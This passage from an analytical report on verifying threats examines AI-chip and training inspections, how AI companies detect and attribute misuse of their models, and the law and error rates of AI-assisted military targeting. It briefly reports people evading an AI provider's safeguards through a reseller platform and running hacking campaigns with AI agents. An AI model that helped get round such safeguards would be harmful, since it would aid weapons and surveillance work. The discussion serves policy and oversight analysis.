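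Hendrycks and colleagues propose restricting how chips operate. A chip that could run finished models but not train new ones would help rule out both kinds of training. Such chips could still run a finished model as thousands of AI researchers, though, and a government with enough engineers might find a way to remove the restriction.

Training records could help inspectors confirm how much computing went into a model and what data the developer used. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips store a digital fingerprint of a model at intervals during training. The developer would give a record of the run to inspectors, who would repeat short stretches of it to check that each led from one fingerprint to the next. Inspectors would still have to test the model to find out whether it was dangerous.

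Few governments would let a rival's inspectors handle their best model. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI inspectors that would examine the work on site and report only whether it broke the rules. They call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible. Arnold objected in August 2025 that such tools did not exist and might arrive too late. A month later, Hendrycks and Khoja described newer research on verification as "early yet promising". So neither side claimed that governments could rely on these methods yet.

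Even a perfect inspection would show only how the site was being used that day, and a data centre's use can change much faster than that of the enrichment plants the IAEA inspected in Iran.

### What AI companies can see

The companies that run AI models can often read what users ask the models to do, which gives them evidence that satellites cannot provide. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Six involved conventional weapons (three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen). Others involved surveillance for state agencies or biological research with possible military uses.

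An investigation can begin when an automated filter blocks a request. In May 2026, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The scientists wanted to find mutations that made the virus more harmful, and according to the application, the work would take place at a military research institute. Anthropic's staff investigated and found that the request came from a platform through which dozens of researchers secretly used AI models in countries where Anthropic offers no service. In other cases, investigators linked accounts through shared internet connections, used account records, or relied on what users said about themselves. Anthropic similarly combined automated safeguards with investigators to identify 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related misuse in the year to March 2026.

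These methods reveal more about the work than about the people behind it.

| Operation | What Anthropic found | Who it thinks was responsible | What it could not establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket guidance in Yemen | Users wrote guidance software and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success | A weapons cell in the north of the country | Whether the cell ever had a working weapon |
| Drone swarm in Russia | Users built software to let drones choose targets, including people | A small freelance team | Whether the government funded it, as the team claimed |
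| Torpedo defence in China | A user drafted a specification for a weapon's control system | Someone associated with a defence manufacturer | Which person or company |
| Recruitment of Uyghurs in Syria | A user profiled people and tried to recruit informants | A contractor for Chinese state security, with low confidence | Whether this was a contractor or the agency itself |

The Russian team shows how easily attribution could go wrong. Its members claimed that the Ministry of Defence and other state bodies funded them. An analyst who believed them might have reported a secret government programme. Anthropic thought they were freelancers, partly because eight of their nine accounts were used only for ordinary commercial work.

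The skill shown in an attack is also a poor guide to who is responsible. *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (Riley, 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking group that attacked about 50 organisations with teams of AI agents. Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates.

This report includes technical indicators for several operations, so outsiders can check more of it than of Anthropic's 2025 announcement about GTG-1002. Anthropic says its attribution of one hacking campaign to a Russian actor is consistent with public reporting, and Microsoft had separately described a method the hackers used. But the conversations behind most of the findings remain private.

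### From a banned account to government action

Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to these operations, used the findings to improve its safeguards and in some cases passed information to governments and other companies. A mistaken ban can disrupt someone's work, but the company can reverse the ban.

Bans also often fail to stop the work. The operator of the platform for virologists was back within days. The cell in Yemen had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude. In Mali, a consultant had used Claude to build a surveillance system that covers about 25 million SIM cards and writes intelligence files on individual phone numbers. The system runs on local computers with other models, so the ban did not disable it. A government that thought such a project was dangerous might therefore want to go further than an account ban.

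If a government mistook the chikungunya research for a weapons programme and bombed the laboratory, it could kill researchers, end work on a treatment and perhaps release the virus. Anthropic considers the research highly concerning, and the involvement of a military institute makes it more so. But the same experiments could help to develop vaccines, and the company does not claim that any of the scientists in its biological cases intended harm. It withheld their names and countries because identifying them could put them at risk.

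The base rate of harmful projects is a further reason for caution. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity that it associated with the institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. A government that treated a connection to such an institution as sufficient evidence of misuse would mostly act against harmless projects.

Action against suspected misuse could also reach the wrong people. One biology account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Only one had asked for help researching the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Arresting the account holder would have missed that customer, and blaming everyone who used the account would have implicated customers uninvolved in the research.

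If Anthropic tells another AI company which accounts and addresses to look for, and that company reports the same people, the second report is not an independent check. Evidence from outside the companies would be more useful. The rocket launch in Yemen, for example, could have left debris or shown up on radar, so a government could try to confirm it without relying on Anthropic. A grant application leaves no such trace, so confirming what the virologists were doing would take a visit to the laboratory or a source inside it.

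## Standards for verifying a target

The law of war would require a government to check what a laboratory like the virologists' was before bombing it. This duty is separate from the question of whether the government may start a conflict at all. It applies even to the first missile, because an attack on another state begins an armed conflict.

### What the law requires

The main treaty on verifying targets is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. Under Article 50, a person counts as a civilian if their status is in doubt. Under Article 52, attackers who are unsure whether a normally civilian building, such as a house or school, has a military use must presume that it does not.

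The Protocol binds the more than 170 states that have joined it. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined, but customary law also binds states that are not party to a treaty. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), a legal analysis of the Minab strike, treats the duty to verify as customary law.

The United States long disputed that customary law also includes a presumption of civilian status, and its Law of War Manual, which guides military lawyers, took that position until 2023. The July 2023 revision tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military targets. It does not quantify how strong that information must be.

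The presumption that a site is civilian in cases of doubt helps only if reviewers have doubts. At Minab, they reportedly stayed confident that the site was military, so the presumption did not help the school. Protection in such cases therefore depends largely on how thoroughly Article 57 requires attackers to check a target.

"Feasible" means practicable, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf concludes that a check is feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military drawbacks, such as delay or missed targets. He compares two systems, each with a check that would halve its errors. If 20 of every 100 proposed targets are wrong, the check prevents ten errors. If only one is wrong, it prevents half an error on average, and the delay may not be worth it. But a faster system also proposes more targets. Across 13,000 strikes, roughly the number in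 the first weeks of the Iran war, halving a 1% error rate would prevent 65 mistakes.

Orenstein argues that feasibility requires at least reasonably current data, and that the data on Minab hardly met this standard for a fixed building whose conversion was visible in public satellite images. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds that an army cannot use time pressure it created itself to excuse a missing check. This objection is especially strong against preventive action, because a government that attacks over a danger some years away chooses its own date and can usually choose a later one.

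A breach of the duty to verify is not automatically a war crime. Orenstein, writing in March on the facts then known, thought that a mistake caused by old records fell well short of the intent required for a prosecution under the International Criminal Court's statute. But the UN-backed mission later found grounds to suspect a war crime. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, accepts that criminal law should require intent, but points out that this leaves victims of accidents with no legal remedy. She proposes a compensation system, which would also give armed forces a reason to make fewer mistakes.

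### "Reasonable certainty" and "near certainty"

In wartime, US policy usually requires an attacker to have "reasonable certainty" that the object is a lawful military target. In 2013, President Barack Obama introduced a stricter standard for strikes on terrorism suspects outside active war zones, requiring "near certainty" that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. Donald Trump loosened the rules for such strikes in 2017, Joe Biden tightened them in 2022, and Trump loosened them again in early 2025, according to press reports.

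Those rules were never meant for a war between states, such as the one with Iran. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, after the Minab strike. The document is not public, but the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) describes parts of it. An updated section says that each combatant command, such as Central Command, should issue guidance on reducing civilian injuries and consider criteria for positive identification of a target. This leaves the details largely to the commands, whose rules of engagement are normally secret, so the public cannot tell how certain US forces had to be at Minab, or how certain they have to be now.

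Neither "reasonable certainty" nor "near certainty" has an official percentage. If a commander took reasonable certainty to mean 90%, and each of 1,000 targets only just met that standard, about 100 of them would be wrong. At 99%, about 10 would be. A stricter standard could prevent many strikes on doubtful targets, such as the car in Kabul. It would probably not have saved the school in Minab without new information, because reviewers who trusted the existing record could sincerely have said they were nearly certain.

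### Where an AI-assisted identification can go wrong

Wolf divides verification with AI into stages and asks what could go wrong at each. The table applies his main distinctions to cases with and without AI.

| Stage | Question | Example of an error | Check it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Which kinds of people or objects are lawful targets? | Counting civil defence workers as fighters | Lawyers review the definition before anyone runs the software |
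| Classification | Does this person or object belong to one of those kinds? | Listing a school as a naval facility | Staff measure how often the method is wrong, then test each result against evidence the software did not use |
| Identification and location | Is this the listed person or object, and is it here? | Bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 instead of a Yugoslav arms agency | Staff confirm identity and position separately, shortly before the attack |

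Older targeting procedures often classified and located a target in one step, as when a soldier saw an enemy uniform. Software that picks a name from phone records classifies a person whose location is unknown, so someone must find that person later, probably by a different method with its own errors.

According to Wolf, the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target covers every stage of an attack, because carelessness at one stage can undo the work at another. He imagines planners who gather extra evidence that a factory is a military target, then order pilots to attack from too high up to tell the factory from similar civilian ones nearby.

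For classification, he distinguishes two ways a person can check the software. A reviewer can look at some of the same data and ask whether the result seems plausible, or can apply a test the software has not used. A plausibility check may catch an absurd result, but it is likely to repeat any mistake in the data. Lavender's reviewers reportedly applied a separate test, whether the target was male, but it was nearly useless for identifying male civilians.

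Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) uses Wolf's framework to place the Minab error at the classification stage. This seems right, since naval bases are lawful targets and the missiles hit the building that planners had chosen. The article also argues that commanders must verify the reliability of the AI system as well as the target. That would be useful, but a perfect test result for Maven would not have corrected an outdated entry in its source database.

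### Eight proposed checks

Several organisations and officials have suggested more specific safeguards, and the table lists eight. The figures for the time each would take are rough estimates, except for the vetting deadlines, which come from the Joint Chiefs' 2016 instruction.

| Check | Who supports it | Error it would catch | Cost in time | Status in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory vetting | A former intelligence official quoted by the Los Angeles Times, at least for the first day of a war | A wrong description of the target | Ten working days per batch, or 48 hours if urgent | Optional under the April 2026 doctrine |
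| Expiry dates on records | Follows from Orenstein's demand for current data | A description that was once true | Months for a whole country | Warnings existed, but commanders could override them |
| Linked databases | The Pentagon's own doctrine | A correction that planners never see | Years to build, then very little | An official goal, years behind schedule |
| Comparison with public maps and websites | Targeting experts quoted by the Los Angeles Times | Civilian use that is publicly known | Minutes, plus a review of each mismatch | The Pentagon began an effort along these lines in June 2026 |
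| A search for disqualifying evidence | Palantir | Contradictions already in the files | Minutes, plus a review of each warning | A company product, not a legal duty |
| Tests on protected emblems | Just Security | Software that proposes attacks on marked aid workers or hospitals | Weeks before deployment, none per strike | No specific requirement |
| A team that challenges each assessment | Lieutenant General Sami Said, after the Kabul strike | Confirmation bias | Minutes to hours | Part of the 2022 reforms, which the Pentagon has since largely dismantled |
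| Restored civilian-harm staff | Crootof | Civilians whom nobody else was looking for | Hours to days | The Pentagon can decide how many to employ |

### Keeping the record current

Mandatory vetting has the firmest basis in existing procedure, but it might not have saved the school. Earlier reviews had not corrected the building's entry in the target database, and a vote based only on that entry would not have caught the error. A useful rule would therefore require at least one recent piece of evidence from outside the database.

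An expiry date would force someone to look for that evidence. Commanders reportedly ignored the warnings, but a strict expiry date would remove the target from the strike list until someone had confirmed it. The expiry period should start from the last new evidence about the site. If it restarted whenever someone opened the file, the unsuccessful reviews of the Minab building would have kept its entry valid.

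Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, relays CNN's finding that much of the data on the first targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites before fixed ones. This order makes sense for finding missile launchers, which move, but an attacker who delays checking fixed sites is most likely to miss a change in a building's use, such as a barracks becoming a school.

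Keeping every record current would take a long time. The Los Angeles Times reports that the intelligence agencies, starting in 2017, took more than a year to update several thousand old targets in North Korea using new satellite images and other sources. If "several thousand" means 3,000, updating 1,000 targets at that pace would take at least four months. A government expecting an attack within days could not wait. But it could leave unconfirmed buildings off the first day's target list, or require a named commander to record why a building had to be struck before it was confirmed.

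Linking databases would have directly addressed the loss of the analyst's note about Minab. Historically, at least two systems that analysts use to record remarks on satellite images have not been connected to the official target database. The revised doctrine states that "no single interoperable solution has emerged" and instructs staff not to rely on local databases. But MIDB, the database from the 1980s, remains the authoritative source for both target lists and no-strike lists, so an error there can affect both.

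Better links between databases would spread mistakes as efficiently as corrections, so each copied entry would need to show its source and when someone last observed what it describes.

### Software that looks for reasons not to strike

Residents and businesses supply much of the information on public maps, so these maps can be an independent check on a military database. An automatic search would very likely have found the school in Minab, which had its own website. The check would be less reliable where maps are poor, and an enemy could post false listings to protect real bases. A match with a school should therefore send the target to a person for review, rather than rule it out automatically.

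Palantir's new tools for rechecking intelligence also flag anything that could disqualify a target, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. Palantir has a commercial reason to promote the tools, and TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) links the company's new focus on civilian protection to the challenge it faces in a divided Washington. No published test shows how many bad targets the tools find.

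Even a mediocre tool of this kind could save a lot of work. Suppose that 5 targets on a list of 1,000 are wrong, and that the software flags 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the others. It would flag 4 wrong targets and about 50 correct ones. At 20 targets per vetting session, staff could examine all 54 in three sessions, instead of the 50 needed for the full list. A false alarm from this tool takes a few minutes of an analyst's time, whereas one from software that searches for weapons sites can lead to an attack on a harmless building.

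One wrong target would remain among the 946 that the software did not flag. If staff relied on the lack of a flag, as some reportedly did with Maven, they could miss errors they would otherwise have caught. The military would need to measure how many wrong targets the tool missed and tell reviewers the result. It could perhaps do this by hiding known schools and hospitals in practice lists.

Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* proposes a narrower test, which targeting software would fail if it recommended a strike where a protected emblem, such as the red cross or red crescent, was present. Before deployment, commanders would also have to confirm that the software had passed tests for local aid groups and civilian conditions. The article asks the International Committee of the Red Cross to set up a working group on training data and standards. It argues that the Pentagon, by not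 having a specific requirement, falls short of its duty to take feasible precautions.

Such a test would be cheap and easy to grade, but it would cover few of the known errors. Neither the school in Minab nor the car in Kabul was a marked medical site or vehicle. The article also mentions the aid convoy of the charity World Central Kitchen, whose workers Israeli forces killed in Gaza in April 2024. The cars carried the charity's own logo, which is not one of the emblems in the Geneva Conventions. Israel's military said its drone could not see the logo at night, so a test on clear daytime pictures would have been of little use. A fair test would use the same sensors at the same hours as real operations.

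Just Security suggests that software might have flagged the Kabul car because loading water containers resembled preparing a car bomb. Official accounts of that strike attribute the mistake to people watching live video. Even so, old data about car bombs could mislead software in a later war, which is a good reason to repeat tests whenever the enemy or the country changes.

### People whose job is to object

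The challengers Said proposes are most useful when a team has watched something ambiguous for hours. The Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists would look for different things, using knowledge of schools, clinics and daily life that the team may lack. At Minab, a challenger who had only the old record might have found nothing suspicious in it.

The Pentagon began building this capacity with an action plan in August 2022 and hired about 166 people, according to Crootof. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, drawing on ProPublica, reports that around 200 people were assigned to the work, about 30 of them at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The second figure may count everyone with such duties, not only new hires. Most commands kept no more than one adviser after the cuts, though Central Command later refilled a handful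 of posts. A 2022 law requires the Center to exist, but that requirement does not ensure that it has enough staff.

Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents in Afghanistan, which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm. Smaller bombs and better estimates of blast damage do little to protect people mistaken for the enemy. If the same proportion holds elsewhere, specialists should spend about as much effort verifying what a target is as predicting who might be near it.

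The study also found that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. Crootof takes this as evidence that protecting civilians makes forces more effective. Better intelligence could have improved both figures, so the finding does not prove that safeguards caused the success. But it does count against the view that protecting civilians must make missions less successful.

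### Whether better software would mean fewer mistakes

Wolf sees no inherent reason why a method that uses AI should produce more false positives than a purely human one. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to miss the school. He compares military AI to self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers even though each crash attracts attention.

The comparison with cars depends on knowing the error rate. Regulators can compare crashes per mile, but the Pentagon does not publish the share of Maven's proposed targets that turn out to be wrong. The software also changes how many attacks a command can carry out. Suppose people choose 1,000 targets and get 1% of them wrong, making 10 mistakes. Software that halved the error rate but let the command strike 3,000 targets would lead to 15 mistakes. Albergotti himself accepts that automation could "make deadly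 errors at scale".

Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether AI made a particular mistake is too narrow, because AI can entrench existing failures. Minab fits this argument, since faster planning left less time to correct an old record. But the outcome depends on how the military uses the time the software saves. A command could use it to check the same targets more thoroughly, but in the Iran campaign the military apparently used much of it to strike more targets.

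Crootof blames the Pentagon's process more than its technology. The 2022 civilian-harm plan already included instructions to use AI tools to reduce risk. The case is strongest for software that can only remove targets or send them back for review, because its false alarms delay attacks but do not cause them. There is much less evidence that software which proposes targets makes civilians safer, and Shabibi's analysis of Somalia found none.

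### Proposals before Congress and the United Nations

Publishing error rates would help to settle this dispute. Just Security asks Congress to use annual defence legislation to require the Pentagon to disclose whether targeting algorithms played a part in any incident that harmed civilians, even if they only supported a human decision. The reported Minab provisions in the House and Senate versions of the fiscal 2027 defence bill are narrower. They would require the Pentagon to hand over its investigation of the strike, which could help Congress choose between possible checks, but they would not make any compulsory.

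*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy in Focus, objects that when a strike causes grave harm, nothing requires the Pentagon to pause, commission an independent audit and explain publicly what happened. Stopping a whole campaign could be dangerous while the enemy was still firing. A pause limited to targets with records as old as the school's would carry much less risk. Some Pentagon personnel reportedly knew within hours that US forces had probably hit the school, so such a pause could have begun before most of the campaign's strikes.

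A United Nations General Assembly resolution of December 2025 led to informal talks on military uses of AI in Geneva in June 2026. Such talks cannot create binding rules. In its briefing for the talks, Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. It would last until states met conditions including meaningful human control, reliable systems and openness about how armed forces use them.

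A moratorium would end the use of AI to produce long target lists, but it would not update the records people use to write their own lists. Its wording might still allow software that only looks for reasons to remove a target, since that software would not be the basis for an attack. The UN hosts separate talks on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention. A treaty on those weapons would probably not cover a system like Maven, because a person must approve its recommendations.

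## Standards of proof for acting first

A government can identify a target correctly and still have no good reason to attack it, because nobody there is planning harm or another state is behind the threat. Whether to use force at all depends on how sure the government is that a threat exists and who is behind it.

### The threshold

Let p be the probability that the threat is real. Let L be the loss that action would avoid if the threat is real, and H the harm that action would do if it is not. Acting gains p × L on average and costs (1 − p) × H, so it pays only when

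p > H / (H + L)

If a mistaken strike would do three times as much damage as a missed attack, the threshold for striking first is a 75% probability that the threat is real. The threshold falls to about 5% if a missed attack would do 20 times as much damage as a mistaken strike.

The probability has to cover every judgement in the case for acting. A government that is 90% sure of a plot, and 80% sure that a particular state is behind it if it exists, is only 72% sure of both. L should include only the loss that the action would prevent beyond the next-best option, such as better defences or negotiation, minus the harm and expense of the action itself. If sabotage would prevent only half the expected loss, L halves and the 75% threshold rises to 86%.

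H includes lost credibility. If a mistake led allies to ignore the state's next warning, and this added harm equal to L, the threshold would rise from 75% to 80%. Nobody can measure this harm precisely, but after the weapons expected in Iraq were not found, George W. Bush would not bomb Syria's reactor without firmer intelligence.

The journalist Ron Suskind reports in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) that Vice President Dick Cheney wanted to respond to a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty. By the formula, a 1% threshold is right only if the loss avoided is at least 99 times the harm of a mistake. That threshold would justify attacking all 109 flagged sites in the imaginary search for weapons plants, even though about 100 of them were harmless.

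### When another check is worth the wait

Suppose the harm from acting on a false threat (H) is three times the loss prevented by acting on a real one (L), and the government is 80% sure the threat is real. Measured in units of L, acting now has an expected gain of 0.8 − (0.2 × 3) = 0.2. Suppose an independent check would confirm 90% of real threats and wrongly confirm 10% of false ones. If the government acts only after a confirmation, the expected gain is (0.8 × 0.9) − (0.2 × 0.1 × 3) = 0.66. The check raises the expected gain by 0.46, or nearly half of L.

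Delay reduces this value because a real attack may come, or the target may move, before the check is finished. In this example, the government should still wait unless the chance of losing its opportunity in one of these ways is above about 64%. Governments that say they cannot wait rarely publish an estimate of this chance.

A check is pointless if no result would change the decision. With a threshold of 5%, the government in the example would attack even after a negative result lowered its estimate from 80% to 31%. Leaders who describe the danger as almost unlimited therefore remove most of the reason for checking. Only a much stronger test, such as an inspection inside the building, could then change their decision.

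### Imminence in international law

The UN Charter prohibits states from using force against each other except in self-defence or with Security Council authorisation. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers read these words literally and hold that a state may use force in self-defence only once an attack has begun. Others think "inherent" preserves an older customary right to forestall an imminent attack.

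The usual statement of that older right comes from the *Caroline* affair. In 1837 British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and burned a steamer that was supplying rebels. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, wrote in 1841 that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that its response had to be proportionate.

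The formula, read strictly, covers only states that have no time to check anything. It still gives some protection against error, because preparations for an attack usually become easier to see as the attack approaches. The disagreement over Russia's troops around Ukraine showed that this protection is incomplete.

UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan said in 2005 that Article 51 covers imminent attacks, while many states in the Non-Aligned Movement have opposed any broadening of its text. Preventive force has much less support. After Israel bombed Osirak in 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

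### What the International Court of Justice has demanded

The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, has ruled on how a state must prove that it was attacked, but it has never decided whether a state may strike first against an imminent attack.

In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the United States claimed to be defending El Salvador against Nicaragua, which it accused of arming Salvadoran rebels. The Court found too little evidence that Nicaragua's government was responsible for the flow of arms, and held that supplying arms would not in any case amount to an armed attack. It also warned that many press reports may come from one source, in which case they have "no greater value as evidence than the original source". Treating repeated reports as independent evidence also made Curveball's claims look better supported than they were.

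*Oil Platforms* (2003) dealt with attribution. The United States had attacked Iranian platforms in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988, after a missile hit a US-flagged tanker and a mine damaged an American warship. The Court put the burden of proof on the United States. Iran and Iraq were at war, and both had laid mines. The United States had found other mines nearby with serial numbers that matched Iranian ones. The Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and rejected the claim of self-defence.

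A government trying to prevent an attack will rarely have evidence as good as a serial number. But the Court rules years later, and only when it has jurisdiction, so its standard of proof restrains governments mainly because they expect to have to justify their actions eventually.

### "Clear and convincing" evidence and the Bethlehem Principles

The American international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell argued in *Evidence of Terror* (2002) that a state claiming self-defence needs "clear and convincing" evidence. US courts use this standard in some civil cases, and it lies between "more likely than not" and "beyond reasonable doubt". In a 1982 survey by the legal scholar C.M.A. McCauliff, federal judges put it at a probability of about 75% on average. The formula gives that threshold if a mistaken attack would do three times as much harm as a justified one would avoid.

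No treaty adopts O'Connell's standard, and Judge Rosalyn Higgins complained in *Oil Platforms* that the Court had not said which standard it was applying. A fixed standard also ignores the stakes. A state that thought a nuclear attack on it was 50% likely would have to hold back, even if the loss would be many times the harm of acting first by mistake. But each government estimates its own L, and a frightened or ambitious one will overestimate it. A fixed standard limits how far a government can use that estimate to justify acting first. This argument is strong in preventive cases, where there is usually time to gather more evidence, but weaker when an attack may be hours away.

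In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to Britain's Foreign Office, published looser principles for self-defence against armed groups. Whether an attack is imminent would depend on factors including its probability, its likely scale, whether it is part of a continuing pattern of attacks, and whether there will be another chance to prevent it with less harm to others. A state need not know where or how the attack will come if it has a "reasonable and objective basis" for thinking it imminent. Britain and Australia later endorsed this approach to imminence.

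Critics object that this stretches "imminent" to cover preventive action. The attack on al-Shifa shows the danger, because US officials knew of no specific plan to use chemicals but could have pointed to a pattern of al-Qaeda attacks. Bethlehem's factors also cover the probability and scale of the attack much more than the consequences of being wrong. In their favour, armed groups hide their plans, and a state that has already suffered several attacks should not have to know where the next one will happen before it acts.

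The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Bethlehem mainly relaxes what a state must know about when and where an attack will come, while O'Connell addresses how strong the state's evidence must be. A government could accept uncertainty about the date and still require clear and convincing evidence of who was planning the attack.

### The US standard for intelligence judgements

Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), rather than any of these legal tests, sets the standards for how US intelligence analysts write assessments. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, published it as *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive stems from a law Congress passed in 2004, partly in response to the Iraq estimate.

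ICD 203 assigns each probability word a numerical range. The last column below applies the threshold formula to those ranges to show the largest harm from a mistake, as a multiple of the loss avoided, at which acting would still be worthwhile.

| Wording | Probability | Largest H at which action pays |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | 0.01 to 0.05 times L |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0.05 to 0.25 times L |
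| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0.25 to 0.8 times L |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | 0.8 to 1.2 times L |
| Likely | 55–80% | 1.2 to 4 times L |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 4 to 19 times L |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 19 to 99 times L |

A threshold of 75% falls inside the range that "likely" covers, so a president who reads that a threat is likely cannot tell whether the evidence meets the threshold. For a decision about force, analysts should give a narrower range or say whether their estimate is above or below the threshold.

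Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. But the 2007 version did not define the confidence levels, and agencies have used them inconsistently, according to the National Intelligence University. A writer in The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework for expressing probability, which he finds restrictive and cumbersome.

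Analysts must also separate information from assumptions, describe the age of their sources and the possibility of deception, and assess plausible alternative explanations. They should name developments that would change their judgement. The analysts of Iraq's mobile plants would have struggled to meet this last requirement, because they found a way to explain every failed search.

### What ICD 203 would require of a machine's score

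Suppose an image-recognition model gives a building a score of 95% as a weapons plant. In the imaginary search, where one site in a thousand was real, only 8% of flags were right. Under ICD 203, an analyst should therefore write that the building is "very unlikely" to be a weapons plant, then state in a separate sentence how much confidence they have in this judgement and why. A second, independent flag, even with the same 95% score, would raise the probability to 89%, or "very likely".

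The analyst would also have to say how old the images were, whether the model had been reliable in that terrain, and what harmless building might get the same score. The model's developers may have to supply some of this information. A commander should treat a score that comes without this information as a lead to investigate.

Language models need further rules because they write the interpretation as well as the finding. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) gives the example of a surveillance report on a suspected spy. The software should first state that he ran stop lights and drove the wrong way down a one-way street. It can then suggest that he was evading surveillance, and should cite its grounds. In Kabul, the equivalent would have been to report that men were loading containers into a car and to list explosives as one possible explanation.

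McMahon, a US intelligence analyst, noted that ICD 203 does not explicitly address technology, and proposed adding a duty for analysts to rely on their own judgement when they use generative AI. A separate directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), now covers part of this. Staff stay accountable for conclusions they draw with AI and must be able to challenge or reject its findings. Agencies must tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it. That exception could easily apply to a planned strike, in which case the officials deciding whether to strike might not know that two reports came from the same model.

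It is not yet clear how to test whether a language model meets these standards. A US Air Force unit poses this as an open research question in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, noting that the same input can produce different outputs. Analysts could at least run the same question many times and report how often the answer changed.

In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), Hughes, Carter and colleagues used interviews, focus groups and a simulated crisis to study how British officials treat AI-assisted intelligence. Officials trusted AI more to identify events than to explain their causes, and trusted it more when other sources agreed. Both instincts are sound, provided the other sources are independent. Hughes and colleagues recommend offering officials a short expert briefing on the AI's limitations before high-stakes decisions. They also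 warn that without AI, analysts may miss patterns in data they have no time to read.

### Publishing evidence and letting outsiders judge it

A government that publishes its evidence before acting gives outsiders a chance to find mistakes. In October 1962 the United States showed the Security Council aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba, which settled what the sites were. Powell's 2003 presentation illustrates the limits of publication, because he could show pictures and play recordings but nobody in the room could question Curveball.

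States have no general legal duty to disclose the evidence on which they act. They must report self-defence measures to the Security Council, but Article 51 does not specify what evidence the report should contain. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that states need not publish the information behind a cyber attribution. UN members have accepted a weaker, voluntary norm. A 2015 report by a UN group of governmental experts, which the General Assembly endorsed, says that accusations against states "should be substantiated". It adds that an attack's origin in a country's territory or networks may not be enough to blame its government. That warning would apply to a case like the Hugging Face breach, but the norm does not specify how much evidence is enough or who should see it.

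*Stateless Attribution* (RAND, 2017) proposed an independent consortium of technical and policy experts from companies and universities that would investigate major cyberattacks and publish its findings. Excluding governments from membership would make its conclusions more credible than an accusation by a rival, but the consortium would probably have no access to governments' secret sources.

Such a body would also be slow. In 2018, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons gained the power to name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In its first such report, in April 2020, it blamed the Syrian air force for attacks in March 2017. Findings like this can support sanctions and prosecutions, and may correct a false accusation before it leads to a second strike, but they will rarely arrive in time to inform a decision on pre-emptive action.

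### Stricter proof for acts that cannot be undone

The formula supports requiring more evidence before an irreversible act. Suppose bombing a data centre would do 3 units of harm (H) if the suspicion were wrong and avoid 1 unit of loss (L) if it were right, which gives a threshold of 75%. Covert sabotage might do a tenth of that harm and avoid half that loss, so its threshold would be 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5), or about 38%.

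Governments may use a milder measure more often and underestimate the consequences. If wrongful sabotage had a 10% chance of starting a conflict with a harm of 10, H would rise from 0.3 to 1.3 and the threshold would rise to 72%, almost as high as for bombing. A lower standard for reversible acts is therefore reasonable only if the victim is unlikely to retaliate. Banning an account or blocking a network address is much less likely to provoke retaliation than attacking another state's computers.

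### Asking the suspected state first

Contacting the other party is sometimes the quickest way to test a suspicion, as Hugging Face and OpenAI found when they compared records in July 2026. Two governments in the same position would need a point of contact to do this.

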